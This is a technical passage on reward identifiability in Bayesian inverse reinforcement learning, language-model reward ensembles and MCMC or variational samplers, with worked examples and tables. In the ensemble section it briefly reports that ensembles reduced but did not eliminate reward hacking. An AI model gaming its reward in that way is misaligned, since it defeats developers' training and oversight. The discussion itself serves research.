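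Under subtraction, the difference in reward between any two very different trajectories has a standard deviation of 1.41. Under the published formula, this falls to 1 if one of them is the anchor, so the prior implies weaker preferences between the anchor and another trajectory than between two other trajectories. With five very different trajectories, the published formula gives the anchor a reward of zero and the other four independent Gaussian rewards, so the anchor is again the best with probability 1/16. To subtract instead, a user can write k₀(x, y) for the first exponential and use k₀(x, y) − k₀(x, a) − k₀(a, y) + 1 as the kernel.

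The anchor's error bar is zero by definition, whichever reward is fixed. In the two-action example where the expert takes action 1 in 900 of 1,000 trials, anchoring action 2 gives r2 = 0 and r1 = 2.2 ± 0.1, while anchoring action 1 gives r1 = 0 and r2 = −2.2 ± 0.1. The error bars measure uncertainty in each action's reward relative to the anchor's, so they do not show which action's reward the observer knows more about.

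This can mislead a cautious robot that picks the trajectory with the highest mean reward minus one standard deviation. Before the robot has asked any questions, the anchor scores 0 and distant trajectories score −1, so the robot picks the anchor, no matter which trajectory that is. Bıyık and colleagues' method for choosing questions avoids this problem because it relies on predicted answers, which depend only on differences in reward. Brown and Niekum's bound also avoids it, since a policy's loss is the difference between two values.

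### Offsets in ensembles of reward models

The reward models used to train language models have the same ambiguity, separately for each prompt. Developers train them on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, with a likelihood that depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding any amount C(x) to all the scores for prompt x leaves the likelihood unchanged. To measure uncertainty, developers often train several reward models with different random seeds and check how much their scores differ. Such an ensemble roughly substitutes for samples from a posterior.

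Each model can end up with a different C(x). Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the median and minimum of the scores meaningless. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 10 and 9, and another scores them at 0 and 2. The minimum favours B. If we add 20 to both of the second model's scores, its preference stays the same but the minimum now favours A. The minimum comes from whichever model has the lower offset. The average favours B in both cases, because an offset raises the average for A and B equally.

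Eisenstein and colleagues fix the offsets during training by adding a small penalty on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), the sum of the scores for the preferred and rejected responses. This pulls the midpoint of each pair of scores towards zero without affecting the difference between them. Their ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, partly because all the models in an ensemble sometimes made the same mistake, which centring cannot correct. They did not report how the ensembles performed without the penalty.

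*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) examined how much scores varied across ten reward models and concluded that the variation reflected real differences in learned preferences rather than superficial noise. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, provide a way to check this conclusion, also with ten identically configured models. They measured the variance of the preferred response's score and the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, in which offsets cancel. The last column below estimates how much of the variance in the preferred response's score comes from offsets, assuming that each model's remaining errors on the two responses are independent and equally large.

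| Type of prompt | Variance of score | Variance of difference | Estimated share from offsets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 72% |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 86% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 99% |

Most of the variation in raw scores has no bearing on which response is better, although the models' preference rankings also differ, especially in chat. The spread of raw scores is therefore a misleading measure of uncertainty about preferences. It is larger for reasoning than for chat, even though the models' rankings agree far more for reasoning.

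Offsets can also hide which responses are uncertain. Suppose two responses have error variances of 0.05 and 0.5, and the offset adds a variance of 4.5 to each. The total variances are 4.55 and 5.0, which differ by only about 10% even though the error variances differ tenfold. A method that penalizes each response by its own total variance would penalize the two almost equally.

Banerjee and colleagues avoid this in their theory by also using the covariances between responses. Training a language model moves probability from some responses to others, so the changes in probability for each prompt sum to zero. An offset shared by all responses therefore adds nothing to the variance of the expected improvement. Their optimal update in effect subtracts a baseline from the rewards for each prompt.

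*DARC* (2026) centres the scores after training. For each prompt and each reward model, it subtracts the mean score over the candidate responses and divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes the offset, but dividing by the standard deviation also discards the strength of the model's preference, as a unit-norm constraint does. A model that scores two responses at 5.0 and 5.1 then counts as much as one that scores them at 1 and 9.

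Separate zeros can also cause problems within a single model. *Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) trains game-playing agents on differences in value between states, and sets the value of the first state in each recorded stretch of play to zero. The resulting offsets do not bias the learning signal but can make it noisier. The method reduces this noise by comparing the starting states with one another, which puts all the stretches on a common scale.

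Centred rewards can be used to compare responses to the same prompt, but not responses to different prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that, for a reward model trained on pairs, the between-prompt share of score variance can take any value from 0 up to (but not including) 1 without affecting the fit. Training on numerical ratings constrains the offsets because it penalizes scores that differ from the average rating for each prompt.

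Another option is to collect a few absolute judgements alongside the comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that predict both an average reward and how much people disagree about it. Comparisons alone cannot determine both quantities, but the paper proves that adding two coarse labels for individual responses is enough. The labels also improved reward models on four data sets where people's preferences diverged. Like the land prices in the farming study, these labels are data rather than conventions, so they can show that an assumed zero is wrong.

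## Whether proper posteriors and working samplers need hard constraints

Users may also add a hard constraint for technical reasons, either to make the posterior proper or to help a sampler explore it. A proper prior is enough to make the posterior proper. Its total probability is finite, and multiplying it by the likelihood cannot raise that total because the probability of an action never exceeds 1. A uniform prior on a box is proper, but so is a Gaussian prior, which has no boundary.

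Even with a hard constraint, the posterior can be improper if the prior is flat and has an infinite integral. In the two-action example, suppose r2 is fixed at zero and r1 has a flat prior. If the expert takes action 1 in 95 of 100 trials, the posterior is proper. If the expert takes it in all 100, the likelihood approaches 1 as r1 grows, so the integral of the likelihood times the prior is infinite. Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, describe the same problem in motor racing. Four drivers in the 2002 NASCAR season finished last in every race they entered, so lowering their estimated skill always improved the fit. An earlier analysis had to drop these drivers, but Caron and Doucet note that a Bayesian approach does not need to.

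### The PolicyWalk sampler

The case for constraints is stronger when it comes to sampling. Ramachandran and Amir could not compute the posterior directly, so they designed a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler called PolicyWalk. It moves around a grid of possible rewards with spacing δ:

1. Pick a random grid point R, which assigns a reward to every state, and find its optimal policy π.
2. Pick a neighbouring grid point R̃ at random.
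3. Compute the action values of π under R̃. For a fixed policy these are linear in the rewards, so this step is quick.
4. If some action now beats the one that π takes, update π with a few steps of policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm.
5. Move to R̃ with probability min(1, p(R̃ | D) / p(R | D)), and otherwise stay at R.
6. Return to step 2.

In the long run, the average of the visited rewards approaches the posterior mean. On a problem with 16 states, Ramachandran and Amir compared the samples with rewards that had led an expert to the same trajectory, and found the two distributions very close.

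### What the speed guarantee assumes

A sampler is useful only if it converges in a practical number of steps. Ramachandran and Amir's Theorem 4 bounds this number for PolicyWalk under a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax. If Rmax = O(1/N), where N is the number of states, PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps.

The proof relies on a result by Applegate and Kannan about random walks on a cube. It bounds the number of steps by a multiple of

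N² Rmax² L² e^(2κ) log(1/ε)

Here L measures how steeply the log-posterior can change, and κ measures how far it can dip below a straight line between two points. A large κ allows deep valleys between peaks, which a random walk takes a long time to cross. The argument then has three steps:

1. For any fixed policy, the total value of the observed actions is linear in the reward. It is never above their total optimal value, and never more than 2βN·Rmax/(1−γ) below it once multiplied by β. This difference can serve as κ.
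2. L grows in proportion to N, because each observed action adds to the slope.
3. If Rmax shrinks like 1/N, then κ stays constant and Rmax² cancels the growth of L². That leaves N².

The proof uses N for both the number of states and the number of observed actions, so it also assumes that the demonstrations grow no faster than the state space.

The condition on Rmax makes the expert almost indifferent between actions. With 1,000 states, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1/1,000, two action values can differ by at most 2 × 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.02. So in a choice between two actions, the model cannot give either one a probability above 0.505.

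Even this extreme assumption does not produce a useful bound. With these numbers κ is 20, so the "constant" factor e^(2κ) is e^40, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, and the whole bound is a multiple of 10²⁵ steps. The sampler may be much faster than its bound, but the theorem does not show this. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) notes that the bound fails entirely for infinite state spaces and that its quadratic growth soon makes it vacuous for finite approximations to them.

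### Rescaling the answer afterwards

Ramachandran and Amir write that the condition "is not really a restriction". A user can compute the mean reward and then multiply it by a constant without changing the optimal policy.

This is true of the mean once the user has it. But the sampler computed the posterior as if the expert were nearly indifferent, and multiplying the result cannot undo that. Suppose the expert takes action 1 in 95 of 100 trials, with β = 1 and Rmax = 0.001. After multiplication by 1,000, the posterior for d = r1 − r2 is 0.03 ± 0.82. The prior on the same scale was 0 ± 0.82, so the observer has learned almost nothing from 100 choices. With Rmax = 1, the posterior was 1.80 ± 0.12.

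Changing Rmax can also change the recommended action. Suppose an expert chooses between pairs of options, with no later consequences, and picks A over B in 60 of 100 trials and C over B in 9 of 10. With β = 1 and Rmax = 1, the posterior mean reward is about 0.5 for C and −0.15 for A, so an agent choosing between them should take C. With Rmax = 0.001, the likelihood is almost flat, and each option's posterior mean is nearly proportional to its number of wins above chance. A has 10 more than the expected 50, and C has 4 more than the expected 5. The agent therefore takes A, and rescaling the inferred rewards does not reverse this choice.

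A user could keep the expert reliable by raising β to 1,000 while lowering Rmax to 0.001. Apart from units, this gives the same posterior as β = 1 and Rmax = 1. But κ depends on the product of β and Rmax, so the bound now contains e^40,000. The guarantee of fast mixing therefore depends on weak evidence, and changing units does not provide it.

### The missing denominator

The proof also contains a mistake. Ramachandran and Amir treat the denominator of the Boltzmann likelihood as a constant and drop it, both in the proof and in their formula for the posterior. But the denominator depends on the reward, so it does not cancel when the sampler compares two rewards.

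Without the denominator, choosing an action counts as evidence that its value is high, rather than that it is higher than the alternatives. Adding a positive constant to every reward then raises the posterior density, even though it doesn't affect which actions are chosen. In the example with 1,000 states and 1,000 observed actions, moving every reward from the bottom of the box to the top multiplies the density by e^20, or about 485 million. With the denominator, the same shift would not change the density.

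The effect on a posterior can be severe. Suppose an expert faces a choice with no later consequences, with β = 1 and Rmax = 1, and picks action 1 in 95 of 100 trials. The correct posterior means are 0.90 for r1 and −0.90 for r2. The printed formula would give 0.99 and 0.80, because under it the five choices of action 2 count as evidence that action 2 is good.

The box limits how far the printed formula can distort the posterior here. With independent standard normal priors instead, the formula would put the posterior means at 95 and 5. With the Laplacian prior that Ramachandran and Amir also suggest, and σ = 1, the posterior would be improper, because exp(95·r1) grows faster than the prior falls. So the printed formula may need a hard constraint where the correct likelihood does not.

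The theorem is easy to repair. With two actions and the denominator restored, the log-probability of each choice varies by at most 0.02 across the box, so the total for 1,000 choices varies by at most 20. This is the same κ as before, and L still grows in proportion to N. The repaired proof also makes it clearer that the theorem holds because the likelihood of the demonstrations can never differ between two rewards by more than a fixed factor, however large the problem becomes.

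### Sampling action values under a Gaussian prior

Later methods dropped the box. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each reward an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 in their gridworld test. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes action values instead of rewards, which avoids PolicyWalk's repeated planning. It computes the reward from the proposed values with the Bellman equation, then evaluates the prior at that reward and the likelihood at those values. The posterior density of Q is

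p(Q | D) ∝ p(D | Q) × p(r) × det(I − γT^π)

where r is the reward computed from Q, and π is the policy that takes the best action under Q. The determinant corrects for the way the conversion stretches volume, and it is the same one that appears in Lazzati and Metelli's k_π.

Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference in practice, but in the stay-or-move world, omitting it would multiply the prior odds that staying is optimal by 10 at γ = 0.9.

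Because ValueWalk needs no planning, it can also find the slope of the posterior with little computation. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows this slope to propose distant points that are still likely. The table shows the seconds needed to produce one effective sample, which carries as much information as one independent draw. PolicyWalk-HMC also uses the slope but still samples rewards.

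| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk-HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. In the smallest gridworld, the two samplers' posteriors did not differ significantly for any state, and a standard diagnostic indicated that ValueWalk's chains had mixed well. These gains came from better proposals and avoiding planning, since all three samplers used the same unbounded prior. ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. It took 2 to 19 hours on three simulated control tasks, while the approximate method AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

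A Gaussian prior still favours an offset and a scale, because it centres the rewards on zero and its width sets how strong the expert's preferences are likely to be. For a choice between two actions with no later consequences and β = 1, a standard deviation of 10 gives an 84% prior probability that the expert takes the better action more than 95% of the time. A standard deviation of 1 gives 4%. Data can correct the scale but not the offset, and with few demonstrations the choice of width makes a large difference.

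In ValueWalk's gridworld, the goal ended the episode and had a true reward of 10. The posterior over the goal's reward included mildly negative values as well as positive ones, because an expert may head for an exit to escape something worse. The negative values occurred only alongside negative rewards elsewhere. The Gaussian prior determines how much weight these explanations get.

### Approximating the posterior without a sampler

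Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, replaces sampling with variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. A neural network outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, and the prior is a Gaussian process with mean 0 and variance 1. A second network learns one set of action values. A penalty with weight λ keeps the two networks roughly consistent with the Bellman equation.

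AVRIL is fast and works without a simulator, but its second network produces a single estimate of Q*, which corresponds to a single reward. This estimate fixes the reward's position within its equivalence class, as a hard normalization would, even though the demonstrations don't determine that position. Because the two networks are tied together, the reward's error bars are then too small. In the 2024 gridworld test, the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle were extremely unlikely under AVRIL's posterior.

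In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues introduced Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning (QVIRL), which approximates a distribution over action values, including their covariances. They include the covariances because adding a constant to all of a state's action values leaves the likelihood unchanged, and because the Bellman equation links values along a trajectory.

The two-action example shows why covariances matter. With standard normal priors and 900 choices of action 1 in 1,000 trials, the posterior standard deviation is 0.71 for each reward but only about 0.1 for their difference, because the rewards have a correlation of 0.99. A variational method that treats the two rewards as independent cannot match both standard deviations. The usual objective keeps the difference fairly precise but shrinks each reward's standard deviation to 0.10, a seventh of the correct size.

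QVIRL uses the Bellman equation to convert its distribution over action values into a distribution over rewards. The largest of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so the method approximates it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Bajgar and colleagues compared the result with AVRIL on the 100 gridworlds described earlier, using 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference. Policy scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for optimal behaviour.

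| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Score of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

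AVRIL's results were poor even though Bajgar and colleagues tuned λ for it on separate gridworlds. The posterior returned to the prior when λ was too low and collapsed towards a single reward when it was too high.

QVIRL's intervals are about as accurate as the sampler's, without a hard limit on rewards. But its predicted policy was only slightly closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's was. When each method chose a cautious policy, QVIRL's averaged a score of 49.7 over the worst 10% of the reference posterior, compared with 62.1 for ValueWalk's. The true rewards in these gridworlds were Gaussian, like the prior, so the test is much better evidence about how well each method approximates a posterior than about whether a Gaussian prior suits real experts.

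QVIRL also keeps some conventions. It sets the value after a terminal transition to zero, which is a baseline constraint. In continuous environments, it needs a weight on the prior term. This weight does not come from Bayes' theorem, so the user has to tune it.

### Sampling first and normalizing afterwards

A user who wants normalized rewards can still run the sampler without the constraint and normalize each draw afterwards. Statisticians have long debated this approach for the multinomial probit model, in which multiplying all of a shopper's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the shopper's choices. In 1994 Robert McCulloch and Peter Rossi let the scale vary during sampling and divided it out at the end. In 2000, with Nicholas Polson, they fixed one variance at 1 instead, so they could put the prior directly on the normalized parameters.

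The second method can converge much more slowly. Imai and van Dyk (2005), in *A Bayesian analysis of the multinomial probit model using marginal data augmentation*, explain why. These samplers alternate between drawing the shoppers' unseen utilities and drawing the model's parameters. Once the utilities are given, they leave the parameters little room to move, so successive draws are similar. A free scale loosens this link:

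1. Draw a scale α from a prior and multiply all the utilities by it.
2. Draw new parameters and a new α that fit the stretched utilities.
3. Divide by the new α to return to the normalized scale.

The two values of α differ, so the normalized parameters can move further in one step. This tends to help more when the prior on α is wider. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) also states that the unconstrained sampler mixes better for the related multivariate probit model, even though it has more dimensions.

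Better mixing is useful only if it occurs in a quantity the user needs. In 1998, Agostino Nobile added a step that greatly improved mixing in McCulloch and Rossi's first sampler, but Imai and van Dyk found that most of the gain was in the scale, which the data cannot determine. The normalized parameters mixed only slightly better, although the sampler became less sensitive to its starting point.

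Caron and Doucet make the same point about the Bradley–Terry model, which is even closer to Bayesian IRL. The model gives each player a skill λ_i and sets the probability that i beats j to λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j). If λ_i = exp(βr_i), this is the Boltzmann likelihood for two actions, and multiplying every skill by a constant is the same as adding a constant to every reward. The posterior for the total skill Λ is therefore identical to its prior. Caron and Doucet suggest rescaling each draw of the skills so that its total equals a fresh draw of Λ from the prior. They write that this can "drastically improve the mixing", but it doesn't help anyone who needs only the normalized skills.

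They also describe a sampler that keeps the skills summing to 1 throughout, but it mixes slowly when some skills are small. For each game, the sampler in effect simulates drawing players at random until one of the two contestants comes up, and it has to store all the other draws. With 100 equally skilled players, there are on average 49 of these extra draws for every real game, and they hold the skills close to their current values.

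Whether a constraint slows a sampler therefore depends on the algorithm. A constraint slows sampling when it ties together quantities that the algorithm updates separately, or when it replaces a simple distribution with one that is harder to sample from. But it can also help a basic random walk. With normal priors of standard deviation 10 and 900 choices of action 1 in 1,000 trials, the posterior for (r1, r2) is a ridge about 134 times as long as it is wide. A walk whose steps match the width needs roughly 134², or 18,000, steps to travel the length. Confining r1 and r2 to a small box would shorten the ridge and so reduce the number of steps.

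Caron and Doucet's redraw solves this problem without a box constraint, and a Gaussian prior makes the same step possible in Bayesian IRL. The likelihood depends only on the advantages, Adv(s,a). When these are fixed, the rewards are linear in the state values V(s), so under this prior V has a Gaussian distribution that a program can sample exactly. One draw resamples the position within the equivalence class in all S dimensions. Under a box constraint, V is uniform over a region with up to 2SA flat sides, which is much harder to sample.

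Extra parameters also make it easier to make mistakes in a sampler. Imai and van Dyk found an error in Nobile's sampler that could make it converge to the wrong distribution. Jiao and van Dyk (2015), in *A Corrected and More Efficient Suite of MCMC Samplers*, then found two errors in Imai and van Dyk's widely used algorithms. One was in the conversion back to the normalized scale, and the other was ignoring a limit that the observed choices place on the new scale. In a simulation with 50 choices, the errors changed the estimated coefficients slightly and the correlation between utilities substantially. Correcting them raised the effective samples per second for that correlation from 0.06 to 0.87.

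Leaving the scale free does not guarantee convergence either. *The multinomial probit model*, a section of an online econometrics textbook, ran an unconstrained sampler for 110,000 steps on fishing-trip data, and the diagnostics still suggested problems.

### What normalizing leaves in place

Normalizing the draws turns the prior on unconstrained rewards into a prior on normalized rewards, which the user may never have looked at. Imai and van Dyk criticize McCulloch and Rossi's first method because its prior on the normalized parameters is a by-product with no standard form, so users have to simulate from it to find out what they have assumed.

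For the Bradley–Terry model, Caron and Doucet give each player's skill an independent Gamma(a, b) prior. Normalizing the skills gives them a Dirichlet prior that depends on a but not on b. The prior for the probability that one player beats another is then Beta(a, a). With a = 1, this prior is uniform, and there is a 10% chance that one of the two players beats the other more than 95% of the time. With a = 5, which Caron and Doucet used in a simulation, the chance is below 0.01%.

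Their racing results show how much this prior can matter after normalization. P. Jones entered one race and finished fourth, while M. Martin entered 36 and finished twelfth on average. On a logarithmic scale where zero is an equal share of the total skill, the maximum likelihood estimates were 2.74 for Jones and 0.67 for Martin. The posterior means were 0.11 for Jones and 0.79 for Martin.

The shape of a prior on reward weights affects the distribution of their directions after normalization. Independent Gaussian weights of equal variance become uniform on the L2 sphere, but weights drawn uniformly from a box favor directions towards its corners, where the box extends further. With four features, dividing these draws by their L2 norm gives an equal-weight reward 16 times the density of a single-feature reward. After the same normalization, a uniform prior on the L1 surface gives the single-feature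 reward 16 times the density of the equal-weight reward.

With a baseline constraint, subtracting the baseline action's reward from each draw can give a better prior than fixing that reward before sampling. The subtraction produces the correlated prior described earlier, which avoids the bias towards middle ranks.

Fixing the scale of rewards by dividing by a norm gives different results before and after averaging. For example, the draws (4, 0) and (0, 1) have a mean of (2, 0.5), which favours the first feature. Dividing each draw by its norm first gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose mean weights the two features equally. Subtracting the baseline's reward gives the same result in either order, because subtraction and averaging are both linear.
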